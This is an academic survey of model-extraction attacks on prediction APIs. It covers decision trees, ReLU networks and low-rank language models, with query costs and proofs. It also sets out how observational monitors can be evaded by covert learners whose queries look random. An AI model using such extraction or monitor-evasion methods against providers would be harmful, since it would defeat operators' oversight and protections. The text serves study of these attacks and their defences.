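The prediction service BigML returned a confidence score with each label, and the two together served as an identifier for the leaf a query reached. When two leaves had the same label and score, a search that crossed from one to the other missed the threshold between them. This happened often with a spam filter whose 219 leaves had only 78 distinct identifiers, and the copy agreed with the filter on 87% of test inputs.

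BigML also accepted incomplete inputs. If a feature was missing, BigML stopped at the node that tested it and returned that node's values. An attacker could therefore start with an empty input and fill in one feature at a time. At first, only the feature tested at the root changed the answer, so the attacker could copy the tree layer by layer. For the spam filter, this raised agreement to 99.7% and halved the number of queries.

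| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries, complete inputs | Queries, incomplete inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 1,150 |
| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 7,390 |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 21,808 |
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 29,609 |

Tramèr and colleagues ran these tests on their own computers, then repeated the attack on the credit model through BigML. They obtained an exact copy in ten and a half minutes, most of which they spent waiting for answers.

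### Labels alone

A provider can stop path-finding by returning only labels. Copying a tree over n yes-or-no features exactly can then take 2ⁿ − 1 queries, because a function that singles out one secret input is also a tree, with one long branch. Copying a smaller tree approximately takes far fewer queries. In 1993, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour published an algorithm that learns trees from labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that it is also an extraction attack, and that the number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, the number of nodes and 1/ε, where ε is the share of all 2ⁿ inputs on which the copy and the target differ.

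The algorithm relies on parity functions. If "no" is written as +1 and "yes" as −1, the parity of a set of features is their product, and every function of n features is a weighted sum of the 2ⁿ parities. Small trees need only a few of them. For example, the tree that returns x₂ when x₁ is "no" and x₃ when x₁ is "yes" equals

½x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃,

no matter how many other features there are. The squares of the weights always add up to 1. In a tree of depth d, where no path has more than d tests, each weight is a multiple of 1/2ᵈ, so at most 4ᵈ of the weights are non-zero.

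To find those weights, the algorithm first splits the parities into those that include x₁ and those that don't. It estimates the sum of the squared weights in each group, discards any group where the sum is zero, then splits the remaining groups by x₂, and so on. In the example, at most four groups remain after any step.

Each estimate is an average over pairs of inputs that agree on every feature the algorithm has not yet reached. Distinguishing a sum of zero from a sum of 1/4ᵈ takes on the order of 16ᵈ pairs. With n rounds and at most 2 · 4ᵈ groups in each, the total is on the order of 64ᵈ · n, ignoring logarithms, which matches the figure in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*. A passive learner can't make these estimates because it almost never receives such pairs. For example, in the tenth round with 100 features, two random inputs would have to agree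 on all of the last 90.

For a tree of depth d = 10 with n = 100 features, 64ᵈ · n is about 10²⁰, which is more queries than anyone could make. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) gives a later algorithm that learns the tree exactly with order 4ᵈ + 2ᵈ · log n queries, again ignoring some logarithms. For this tree, that is roughly a million queries, which would have cost about $100 at Amazon's old price.

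Counting the possible trees gives a lower bound on the number of queries. Suppose the first nine levels are fixed and use nine features, and each of the 512 nodes at the bottom returns the value of one of the other 91 features. There are 91⁵¹² such trees, so an attacker who gets one bit per query needs at least 3,332 queries, which cost 33 cents, to be sure of an exact copy.

Most commercial trees also test numerical features. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that Kushilevitz and Mansour's method does not extend to such trees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say it can handle features with several values and trees that predict numbers, but in their experiments they sorted numerical features into bins and instead used the importance-weighted active learning of Beygelzimer and colleagues.

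This learner goes through a stream of inputs, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated at random, and keeps a current best tree. For each input, it also builds an alternative tree that labels that input differently. If the alternative fits the earlier answers almost as well, the learner queries the input. Otherwise, it queries the input only with a small probability p. To keep its error estimates unbiased, the learner weights an answer obtained with probability p by 1/p, so an input with a 10% chance of being queried counts ten times.

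| Data set | Accuracy of target | Queries, path-finding | Queries, importance-weighted | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 81.2% | 18,323 | 244,188 | 80.2% |
| GSS survey | 79.0% | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.3% |
| Iris | 86.8% | 246 | 361 | 89.4% |
| Steak survey | 52.1% | 5,205 | 1,334 | 73.1% |

On the census data, withholding the leaf identifiers raised the cost of the attack from $1.83 to $24.42. However, the accuracies measure agreement with the true labels, so they do not show how closely each copy matches its target. The two census trees could disagree on anywhere from 1% to almost 39% of test inputs. On the steak survey, the copy was 21 percentage points more accurate than the target, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21% of inputs. The results therefore do not establish ε-extraction for a small ε.

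### Nearest counterfactuals

Some services explain a decision by giving the smallest change that would reverse it, such as $3,000 more income for a rejected loan applicant. The changed input is called a counterfactual. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows that an attacker can use counterfactuals to copy a decision tree exactly.

The attacker starts with a box containing all possible inputs, queries its centre and asks for the nearest counterfactual, meaning the closest input in the box with a different label. This input lies at one of the tree's thresholds, so the attacker cuts the box there and repeats the procedure on both parts. If a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label. The attack ends when no remaining box contains a counterfactual, which proves that the copy is exact. The attack requires a service that always finds the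 nearest counterfactual and lets the client restrict the search to a box.

Khouna and colleagues evaluated the attack by competitive analysis, comparing the number of queries it needs to discover the tree with the number needed by an attacker who already knows the tree and only has to verify it. Verifying a tree with n thresholds takes at least 2n + 1 queries, one for each threshold and one for each of at least n + 1 regions. The competitive ratio is the largest possible ratio of the queries needed for discovery to those needed for verification.

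Suppose a tree tests feature 2 at the root and tests feature 1 only on one side of the root's threshold. An attacker who knows this can verify the tree with five queries. If an attacker without this knowledge finds that the nearest counterfactual to the centre lies on feature 1's threshold, they split the whole box there and have to find feature 2's threshold separately in each half. This takes seven queries, for a ratio of 7/5.

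The ratio grows quickly with the number of features. With s thresholds on each of m features, the attack can take 2(s + 1)ᵐ − 1 queries. Ten thresholds on each of five features can therefore require 322,101 queries, compared with 101 for verification. Khouna and colleagues proved that no attack that only cuts boxes at counterfactuals has a better worst-case ratio, whichever points it queries. Other kinds of attack might do better, so the result doesn't guarantee a provider a minimum number of queries.

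Their experiments also took far fewer queries than the worst case. They attacked random forests (which combine the votes of many trees) trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. A forest of 100 trees with about 6,900 nodes took an average of 130 queries to copy exactly. One reason is that the data had only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so many of the nodes were redundant. On data sets with more features, the attack's advantage over path-finding was smaller for large trees.

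### What a monitor would have to guarantee

These attacks produce queries that few customers would send. Path-finding sends long runs of inputs that differ in one feature, and Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm sends pairs that agree on most features. An observational defence looks for such patterns in the distribution of a client's queries and cuts off clients who seem to be extracting the model, without altering any answers.

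Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, observe that researchers had proposed one monitor after another, and attacks to evade them, without rigorous guarantees for either side. Ari Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, introduced two definitions that make such guarantees possible:

- A defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely.
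- A defence is sound if it catches clients who are trying to extract the model and stops them before they succeed.

A defence can be complete simply by accepting everyone, or sound simply by refusing everyone, but achieving both is difficult.

An optimistic argument holds that monitoring queries could prevent model extraction. If the defence accepts only clients whose queries look like random inputs, an attacker has to send such queries and should learn no more from the answers than a passive learner would. If no efficient passive learner exists for the model class, no efficient attacker should be able to extract the model. The defence would only have to check that every client's queries fit this pattern, without recognising every possible attack.

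Decision trees seem well suited to this argument. Canetti and Karchmer note that researchers believe trees with at most polynomially many nodes in n are hard to learn from random examples, although they are easy to learn with chosen queries. As with pseudorandom functions, the difficulty is computing time. But the belief concerns the hardest trees in the class. As with other trained models, an attacker with realistic inputs could probably label them through the API and train a similar tree, and a monitor would have no reason to intervene.

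Even for trees that are hard to learn passively, the argument has a gap, because queries can look random to the monitor but not to the attacker, who knows how they were generated. In the same way, an encrypted message looks like random bits to anyone without the key. The provider could close the gap by choosing the inputs itself, but customers need answers about their own inputs.

### Noisy parities and covert learning

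Whether an attacker can exploit this gap depends on how hard it is to learn parity with noise (LPN). In this problem, a learner must find a parity function's secret subset of features from random inputs when each label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half.

Without the errors, slightly more than n examples would usually be enough. Each label gives an equation modulo 2, and the learner can solve the equations by adding them. Noise ruins this method because the errors accumulate. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the sum of 20 labels is wrong 49.4% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss.

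The LPN assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm finds the subset. The stronger, subexponential form is that, for some constant c > 0, even 2^(nᶜ) steps are not enough. With c = 1/2 and n = 10,000, for example, that would be 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. Nobody has proved either form. The best-known general attack, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes about 2^(n/log n) steps, which is consistent with both.

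An active learner can easily find the subset by comparing inputs that differ in one feature, but anyone who sees the queries can do the same calculation. Canetti and Karchmer asked whether a learner could learn from its queries without letting an observer learn the same thing. They give the example of a drug company that pays an outside laboratory to test molecules but doesn't want it to be able to sell the findings to a competitor. The laboratory sees every query and every answer, just as a provider's monitor does.

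A covert learner must produce a good model with high probability, and its queries must reveal no more to an efficient observer than a set of random examples would. Canetti and Karchmer define the second condition using a simulator, as cryptographers do when they define secrecy. The simulator is an efficient program that imitates the learner's queries and the answers to them, given only random inputs with their labels. The learner meets the condition if no efficient test can distinguish the imitation from the real queries and answers. An observer could have produced the imitation without the learner, so watching the learner gives the observer no practical advantage.

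Unlike an ordinary eavesdropper, a provider knows the target model and might use that knowledge to recognise an attack. The definition accounts for this by requiring the guarantee to hold even if the observer has additional information about the target. The observer also can't tell which kinds of model the learner is considering.

Canetti and Karchmer proved that covert learners exist for polynomial-size decision trees over uniformly random yes-or-no features, if the subexponential form of LPN holds. The target can be any function of these features, and the learner finds a model almost as accurate as the best polynomial-size tree. When the target is itself such a tree, the best possible error is zero, so the learner produces a copy with error at most ε.

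### Karchmer's theorem

Karchmer used covert learning to prove a limit on monitoring. If the subexponential form of LPN holds, no efficient observational defence for models computable by polynomial-size decision trees can be sound and still answer clients who send random inputs, which is a basic form of completeness.

The proof uses the defence itself as a test. Suppose a defence accepts 99% of clients who send random inputs but only 90% of covert learners. Running the defence would then help distinguish a covert learner's real queries and answers from simulated ones, because it would reject the real set 10% of the time and the simulated set 1% of the time. If the assumption holds, no efficient test can show such a difference, so the defence must accept covert learners almost exactly as often as it accepts clients who send random inputs. Once accepted, a covert learner gets correct answers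 and produces a good copy.

The proof covers any statistic the monitor can compute in polynomial time, including the output of a neural network trained on past attacks. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the provider uses. A stricter monitor doesn't help, since it would turn away as many clients with random inputs as covert learners.

If the subexponential assumption about noisy parities were false, monitoring would probably not become much more useful. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues showed in 2006 that an efficient algorithm for noisy parities would give an efficient passive learner for polynomial-size trees with uniformly random inputs. An attacker could then send random inputs openly, and a complete defence would have to answer them. The provider would benefit only if someone found an algorithm fast enough to refute the assumption but too slow to help an attacker.

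### Defences outside the theorem

The assumption about inputs is probably the theorem's most important restriction in practice. A covert learner's queries look like independent coin tosses, unlike most customers' data. For example, providers often encode a field with ten possible values as ten yes-or-no features, exactly one of which is "yes". Ten coin tosses produce exactly one "yes" about 1% of the time, and three such fields are all valid about once in a million attempts. A monitor could therefore refuse every invalid input without inconveniencing any customer. This monitor would not be complete in the theorem's sense, so the theorem would not rule out that it is sound. The provider would still have to prove that no attacker can avoid detection by using realistic inputs, which is a different and probably harder problem.

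The theorem also concerns polynomial-size trees as a class, so it gives no information about a particular tree and doesn't automatically extend to a larger class such as neural networks. An attack that copies every tree in the larger class might still fail on its other functions. A covert learner could look for the tree that best approximates a network, but even that tree may be a poor copy.

The theorem concerns growth rates, so it does not give the cost of a particular attack. An attack that needs n⁵ queries for n features counts as efficient, but with 100 features it would take ten billion queries and cost $1 million. The assumption provides no secrecy when the number of features is small. A noisy parity over 20 features has only about a million possible subsets, and a computer can try them all. An attacker could instead query a model that small on every possible input for $105, though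 a monitor might notice.

The limit on the monitor's computing time matters less, since no provider can run a monitor that needs exponentially many steps. For some models, even unlimited time wouldn't help the monitor. Canetti and Karchmer show that a learner can hide its queries perfectly for functions that depend on at most about log n of the n features. The learner must already have correctly labelled random examples that the monitor has never seen, but the result needs no further assumption. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) describes another simple case, in which the learner combines public random examples of a parity function with averages it obtains privately. The number of private averages depends on how much secrecy the learner wants and not on the number of features.

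The theorem does not cover defences that change answers, and the monitor's inability to recognise covert learners limits these defences less. An efficient rule that decides from the queries when to give wrong answers will give them to clients with random inputs about as often as to covert learners. But the errors may affect the two groups differently, because these clients use each answer on its own, while a learner combines many. For linear classifiers, averaging overcame the randomised answers at modest accuracy, but this does not show that a covert learner of trees could overcome errors designed to mislead it.

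Canetti and Karchmer have a partial answer to this problem. In an extended version of their method, the learner starts with some examples it knows are correctly labeled. If someone tampers with the answers, the learner will, with high probability, either produce a good model or notice the tampering and give up. A provider could stop the attack by tampering enough to make the learner give up, but it would also have to give wrong answers to customers whose queries it couldn't distinguish from the learner's.

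## Neural networks with ReLU units

A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives every input in a box the same answer. Many neural networks also divide the inputs into regions, but within each region their output is a linear function of the features. These networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds an intercept, and passes on the result if it is positive or zero if it is not:

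h(x) = max(0, w·x + b).

A ReLU unit with weights w and bias b is active when w·x + b is positive for its input x, and inactive otherwise. Units in the first hidden layer receive the features, units in each later layer receive the outputs of the layer before, and the last layer turns weighted sums into scores. The whole network is linear as long as no unit switches between active and inactive. Its slope changes only where a unit switches, and an attacker who finds such a point can calculate that unit's weights.

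### Reading weights from a kink

Suppose the target has two features and a single unit, f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 3), and returns exact scores. The attacker keeps x₂ at zero and tries x₁ = −10, −9, 9 and 10. The scores are 0, 0, 15 and 17, so the output is flat on the left and follows the line 2x₁ − 3 on the right. The two lines meet at x₁ = 1.5, and a fifth query there returns 0, which matches both lines. If there were several kinks between −9 and 9, the score would normally not match, and the attacker would split the interval in two and search each half.

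The attacker takes one step from the kink in some direction and one step in the opposite direction, adds the scores at those two points, and subtracts twice the score at the kink.

| Direction of the step | Scores on the two sides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 and 0 | 3 |

The first two results are the sizes of the two weights. The third is the sum of those sizes, not their difference, so the weights have the same sign. After 11 queries, the attacker knows that the weights are (2, 1) or (−2, −1). The intercept is then −3 or 3, respectively, because w·x + b is zero at the kink.

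Here the flat side shows which sign is right. In a larger network, other units add slopes of their own on both sides. These slopes cancel out of the calculation if no other unit switches nearby, but they hide the flat side. The attacker then cannot tell max(0, z) from max(0, −z), which have the same kink and differ only by a linear function:

max(0, z) = max(0, −z) + z.

### One hidden layer

With d features and k units in one hidden layer, the target computes

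f(x) = u₁ · max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + u_k · max(0, w_k·x + b_k).

A randomly chosen line crosses each unit's boundary once, so the score along it has k kinks, one for each of the k units. Daniely and Granot credit Milli and colleagues with an earlier method that recovers such networks exactly (*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, 2021). The method requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so the network can have at most d units, where d is the input dimension.

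Daniely and Granot's own method works for any number of units, which the attacker doesn't need to know in advance. It adds a linear term to the copy to correct for any unit with the wrong sign. The attack takes on the order of k · log(1/δ) queries to find the kinks and k · d to measure the weights, where δ describes how far the network is from rare, awkward cases such as two kinks almost on top of each other. Adding a random amount of at most 2⁻ᵈ to every weight almost certainly makes δ large enough to keep the number of queries polynomial.

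No attacker can do much better on a typical network. Doubling a unit's weights and intercept while halving its u leaves the output unchanged, so only the sign of u matters and the network has k(d + 1) unknown numbers. As with linear regression, if an attacker has fewer exact scores than unknowns, infinitely many networks fit them, apart from exceptional cases. For 100 features and 1,000 units, an attacker needs at least 101,000 queries, which would cost $10.10 at Amazon's old price.

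*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) proves a guarantee that includes the difficult cases. In one example, a network with a single feature and three units outputs zero except for a small triangular peak on an interval of width h. Binary search fails because the slope is zero at both ends of the line and usually in the middle. As with narrow intervals, any method needs on the order of 1/h queries to find the peak, even when the attacker chooses the queries and receives exact scores.

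If h is one millionth and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, finding the peak takes about a million queries. But the peak is only half as high as it is wide, so a copy that always returns 0 has a mean squared error below 10⁻¹⁹. The search is worthwhile only if the peak is tall. Multiplying the output by a billion raises the peak to 500 and the copy's error to about 0.08, so the number of queries in any such guarantee must depend on the size of the weights as well as on the permitted error.

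Chen, Klivans and Meka's method divides a random line into short, equal pieces and compares the slopes in different pieces. Each difference suggests a candidate unit, and linear regression finds the combination of candidates that best matches the target. When several units are nearly identical, one candidate can replace all of them. The copy may therefore have a different number of units from the target, but its mean squared error is at most ε on normally distributed inputs. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and the limits on the weights and intercepts.

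Passive learners seem to have a much harder task. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved a lower bound of d to a power proportional to k for learning these networks from random examples with noisy answers. The bound applies only to statistical-query algorithms, which use examples just to estimate averages, as many standard training methods do. It does not cover learners that choose their inputs. An API provider could not rely on it, because Chen, Klivans and Meka's attack needs only polynomially many queries for the same kind of network.

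### Working through the layers

In a deeper network, the attacker recovers one layer at a time, beginning with the first. The boundary of a first-layer unit is flat, so every kink along it gives the same weights. The boundary of a second-layer unit bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary, so kinks at different places along it usually give different weights. This difference lets the attacker pick out the first-layer units and use their weights to calculate the first layer's output for any input. The second layer's boundaries are flat as a function of those outputs, so the same procedure works again.

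The signs now matter more, because the attacker has to know which first-layer outputs are zero. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated extraction as codebreaking. They compared it to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the codebreaker picks messages and studies their encryptions. Their attack works layer by layer on networks of any depth. It needs exact scores and high-precision arithmetic, and the attacker must know the number of layers and the number of units in each. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, give its cost for two networks:

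| Network | Parameters | Queries | Cost at $0.0001 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 100,480 | about 3 million | $297 |
| Three layers | 1,110 | about 228,000 | $23 |

The deeper network took about 200 queries per parameter, compared with 30 for the other.

The number of queries was polynomial, but the running time was exponential in the number of units. Daniely and Granot attribute the exponential running time to trying every combination of signs. A layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues found ways to determine the signs in polynomial time. They applied them to an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units each, and about 1.2 million parameters.

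Foerster and colleagues point out that this experiment tested only the recovery of the signs, which took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, and not extraction of the whole classifier. They note that the experimenters assumed recovering the weights would take little time by comparison. According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), researchers did not demonstrate complete extraction of trained deep networks from scores until 2026.

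Daniely and Granot proved that an attacker who sees exact scores can recover many networks with two hidden layers exactly, using polynomially many queries and steps. Besides excluding special cases, they assume that the first layer has no more units than the input has features, and that a small change in any first-layer output always changes the score. The second assumption holds for most networks whose second layer has at least 3.5 times as many units as the first.

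### A small network that takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries

Some networks that break these conditions are extremely hard to recover exactly. One example has n features and uses two units to limit each feature xᵢ to the range from −1 to 1:

cᵢ = max(0, xᵢ + 1) − max(0, xᵢ − 1) − 1.

A single unit in the second hidden layer then computes the output,

f(x) = max(0, s₁c₁ + … + sₙcₙ − (n − 1)),

where the secret consists of the signs s₁, …, sₙ, each 1 or −1. If even one feature is zero or has the wrong sign, the sum is at most n − 1 and the output is 0. Each query can therefore test only one combination of signs, as with single-point functions, and the attacker may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries to identify the network. With n = 128, that is far more than anyone could make, although the network has only 257 hidden units.

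This lower bound holds even when the attacker can choose any real-valued inputs, see exact scores and use unlimited computing time. It does not contradict Daniely and Granot's theorem, because the first layer has twice as many units as there are features, and at almost every input, small changes to the input leave the output unchanged.

Small differences in the weights can also remove this difficulty. If the two units that limit a feature have slightly different weights, they no longer cut off very large values, and an attacker can usually activate the last unit by sending one. To prevent this, the provider would have to match the weights perfectly or refuse extreme inputs. Training alone would be unlikely to produce a perfect match.

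Even a perfect match protects only the secret signs. As with a single-point function, an attacker can easily approximate the network by always returning 0, unless customers often send inputs with the secret combination of signs.

Some cryptographic functions are hard to copy even approximately, and ReLU networks can compute them on binary inputs. But the security proof for a keyed function covers only those inputs, so it does not automatically protect a network that accepts any number as input. Such a network also returns scores for fractional inputs, where the slopes of its output could reveal information about the key.

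### Finding kinks from labels alone

When the target returns only a label, the attacker can no longer measure slopes. The boundary between two labels is still made of flat pieces, however, and it bends where it crosses a unit's boundary. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, describe an attack that uses these bends, which Carlini and others presented in 2025:

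1. Draw random inputs until two of them have different labels, then use binary search between them to find a point where the label changes.
2. Follow the boundary between the labels in a straight line until it bends.
3. Measure the direction of the boundary on both sides of the bend, using one binary search per feature each time.
4. Collect many bends and group those that belong to the same unit. In the first layer, two bends are enough to give a unit's weights up to scale and sign.
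5. Determine the sign, then move on to the next layer.

The missing scale doesn't matter, because the attacker can adjust the unit's outgoing weights to match.

Measuring the two directions at a bend takes 62,720 queries with 784 features, as in small images of handwritten digits, and 40 queries per binary search. Those queries would have cost $6.27 at Amazon's old price. Carlini and his co-authors nevertheless claimed that the whole attack was polynomial in the number of units and layers. An earlier label-only attack had needed exponential time to find the signs.

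### Units that never switch

The claim assumes that the attacker can find bends from every unit. A unit causes a bend only where it switches, and some units almost never switch. Ito and colleagues call a unit dead if it is almost always inactive and persistent if it is almost always active. If a unit is inactive on one input in a million, the probability that two random inputs put it in different states is only about 1 in 500,000. In their experiments, each unit's share of the bends was proportional to this probability.

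Ito and colleagues trained five networks on pictures of digits and five on pictures of clothes, each with 20 layers and 256 units per hidden layer. The networks classified 94.7% of the digits and 84.8% of the clothes correctly. The researchers then measured how often each unit was active on random inputs from a normal distribution. The probability of switching the unit that switched least in each layer fell exponentially with depth. An attacker who waits for random inputs to switch every unit would therefore need exponentially more queries as the number of layers grows.

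A dead unit passes on nothing, so the attacker can leave it out. Leaving out a persistent unit changes the inputs to the next layer and distorts the weights that the attacker calculates there. Ito and colleagues removed one persistent unit from the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Collecting more bends improved the result at first, but the error levelled off. The remaining error, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle between the true and recovered weights, shrank as networks got wider, roughly in proportion to 1/d for digits and 1/d^1.5 for clothes, where d here is the number of units per layer.

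They also proved an upper bound on this error, and the measured errors closely followed it, although an upper bound cannot show that an error is unavoidable. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the 2025 attack fails on some deep networks unless it uses an enormous number of queries.

The exponential growth was measured on networks trained in one way, with one kind of random input, so it doesn't prove that every label-only attack fails. An attacker who has recovered the earlier layers could search for inputs that make a particular unit switch, instead of relying on random ones. A lower bound would have to cover that strategy too.

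An attacker who wants only the function may not need the missing parameters. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x + 100) and x always lies between −1 and 1. The unit's output is then always 2x + 100. If a unit in the next layer multiplies this by 3 and subtracts 290, it gets 6x + 10. The attacker can put 6x + 10 directly into the copy. Allowed queries cannot reveal that the 6 is the product of 2 and 3, and customers would not notice if the copy used different factors.

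Ito and colleagues use the same idea in their remedy, cross-layer extraction. The attacker looks at bends from units in the next layer, which do switch, and solves for two sets of weights together. One set applies to the ordinary units in the current layer, and the other applies to the outputs of the previous layer, which reach the next layer through the persistent units. If there are several persistent units, the attacker learns only combinations of their weights, but the copy can still reproduce the output by computing these combinations without a ReLU.

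In tests on networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent units in one layer, the method found the correct number of units and recovered the space of possible combinations almost perfectly. If there are n persistent and m dead units, and each leaves its usual state with probability at most ε, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. With 100 such units and an ε of one in a billion, the copy is wrong on at most one input in ten million.

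This probability applies to the inputs the attacker used to decide which units never switch. The tests used random noise, but customers might send photographs, and a unit that is always active on noise could be inactive on some photographs. An attacker could check for this with realistic inputs, but not without any data.

The calculations also assumed that the attacker could locate every bend without error. Ito and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption and carried out the whole attack using only labels, on trained networks with 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies gave the same label as the target networks on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. This shows that the attack can work in practice, but only for very small networks. It does not show how often the copies and targets agree on pictures.

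Part of the improvement came from finding the signs with fewer queries. The 2025 attack followed the boundary away from each bend and compared how soon deeper units switched in the two directions. It used between 100 and 1,000 bends per unit, and its tests on trained networks relied on access to the target's internal calculations. The newer method compares directions the attacker has already measured, and in most cases needs no further queries. With 50 bends per unit, it found 506 of 510 signs in a network with five hidden layers of 128 units. At $6.27 per bend, collecting 50 bends for each of the 640 units would still cost about $200,000, even if the attacker spent no queries on units already covered.

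### Unknown architectures and finite precision

Most of these attacks on deep networks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, which providers often keep secret. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker with exact scores can find the architecture during the extraction. The attacker guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on. If the guess is too high, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each excess unit, so a guess of 20 for a layer with 16 units produces four zeros. In experiments on fully connected networks, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, the attack recovered both the architecture and the parameters.

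Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same small filter to many patches of an image. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover such a network's architecture from scores or from labels. A recovered weight vector is zero outside the patches that affect the unit, so the positions of the nonzero weights reveal the filter's size and how far it moves between patches. For a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, finding all the parameters took about 1.46 million queries with scores, or $146. Finding the architecture took no extra queries, because the attacker could reuse the answers needed for the parameters.

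Returning fewer scores is also a weak defence. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies a variant of the ReLU that multiplies negative values by a learned number instead of replacing them with zero. An attacker who sees only the few highest scores can still extract such a network with polynomially many queries and steps.

Low precision may be a more serious obstacle. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which studies extraction by measuring power consumption, states that the query-based attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on small or simple networks. It concludes that they do not apply to its larger convolutional models, which use 16-bit numbers. Near a score of 10, consecutive values in the usual 16-bit format are 0.0078 apart, compared with about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the 64-bit format. If the attacker has to take tiny steps to avoid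 crossing another unit's boundary, rounding may hide the change in slope.

Limited input precision can cause a similar problem. The attacks assume that the service accepts any real number, but an ordinary image has only 256 levels per colour, so the attacker cannot change a pixel by less than 1/255 of its range. For linear models, an attacker could overcome rounded scores by searching for the points where they jump, but a deep network rounds inside every layer, so the exact equations no longer hold. This makes the known attacks harder but does not rule out others.

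These obstacles protect the exact parameters better than they protect the predictions, because an attacker with realistic inputs can still label those inputs through the API and train a new network on them. The layer-by-layer attacks are more useful to an attacker who has no realistic inputs or wants the weights themselves. Daniely and Granot note, for example, that an attacker with the trained model may be able to reconstruct sensitive training data from it.

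## Language models with low-rank structure

A ReLU network always returns the same scores for the same input, but a language model usually returns text drawn at random, so the secret is a probability distribution. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all sequences of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This definition does not include the model's architecture.

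The usual error measure for such targets is total variation distance. It is the absolute difference between the probabilities that the copy and the target give a sequence, summed over all sequences and halved. If the distance is 0.01, the two models' probabilities for any event, such as the text containing a particular word, differ by at most 0.01.

In a conditional query, the attacker chooses a prefix, called a history, and receives one random continuation, called a future. Customers ordinarily use a text-completion service in the same way. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) introduced conditional queries as a way to learn sequence models that are hard to learn from random examples.

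### Rank in a model with two hidden states

Even a two-letter vocabulary gives about a million sequences of 20 letters, so an attacker has to assume some structure. One such structure is low rank, which is defined using a table with a row for every history of a given length and a column for every future. Each entry is the probability of that future after that history. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows from which weighted sums can produce all the others. A language model has rank S if the rank of this table is at most S for every length of history.

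Hidden Markov models have low rank. Such a model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token from each state it visits. Suppose there are two states, X and Y, and the model starts in either with equal probability. It emits "a" with probability 0.9 in X and 0.2 in Y, and "b" otherwise. After each token, it stays in its state with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches.

| History | Probability that the next state is X | Next letter is "a" | Next two letters are "aa" |
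|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.746 | 0.722 | 0.527 |
| ab | 0.331 | 0.432 | 0.272 |
| ba | 0.572 | 0.601 | 0.421 |
| bb | 0.226 | 0.358 | 0.207 |

The history affects the future only through the probability that the next state is X. Every row is therefore a mixture of the same two distributions, one for each state, and the table has rank 2 however long the histories and futures are. For example, the row for "ab" is 0.202 times the row for "aa" plus 0.798 times the row for "bb", in these columns and all others. In general, a hidden Markov model with S states has rank at most S.

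### From random samples to conditional queries

A passive learner who sees only random texts may be unable to learn a low-rank model in feasible time. For example, a hidden Markov model can generate 100 random bits followed by the parity of a secret subset of them, with the parity wrong 10% of the time. It needs only a few hundred states, because it only has to track its position and the parity so far. Learning this model from random texts means learning a parity from noisy examples, which is the problem behind Karchmer's limit on monitoring. Statistics about short stretches of text do not help, because those stretches look like coin tosses.

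Conditional queries make the same model easy to learn. The attacker sends a history with a 1 in one position and 0 in the other 99, then reads the last bit. If the position holding the 1 belongs to the subset, the last bit is 1 with probability 0.9. By repeating the query 29 times for each position and taking the majority answer, the attacker finds the whole subset with 99% confidence in 2,900 queries.

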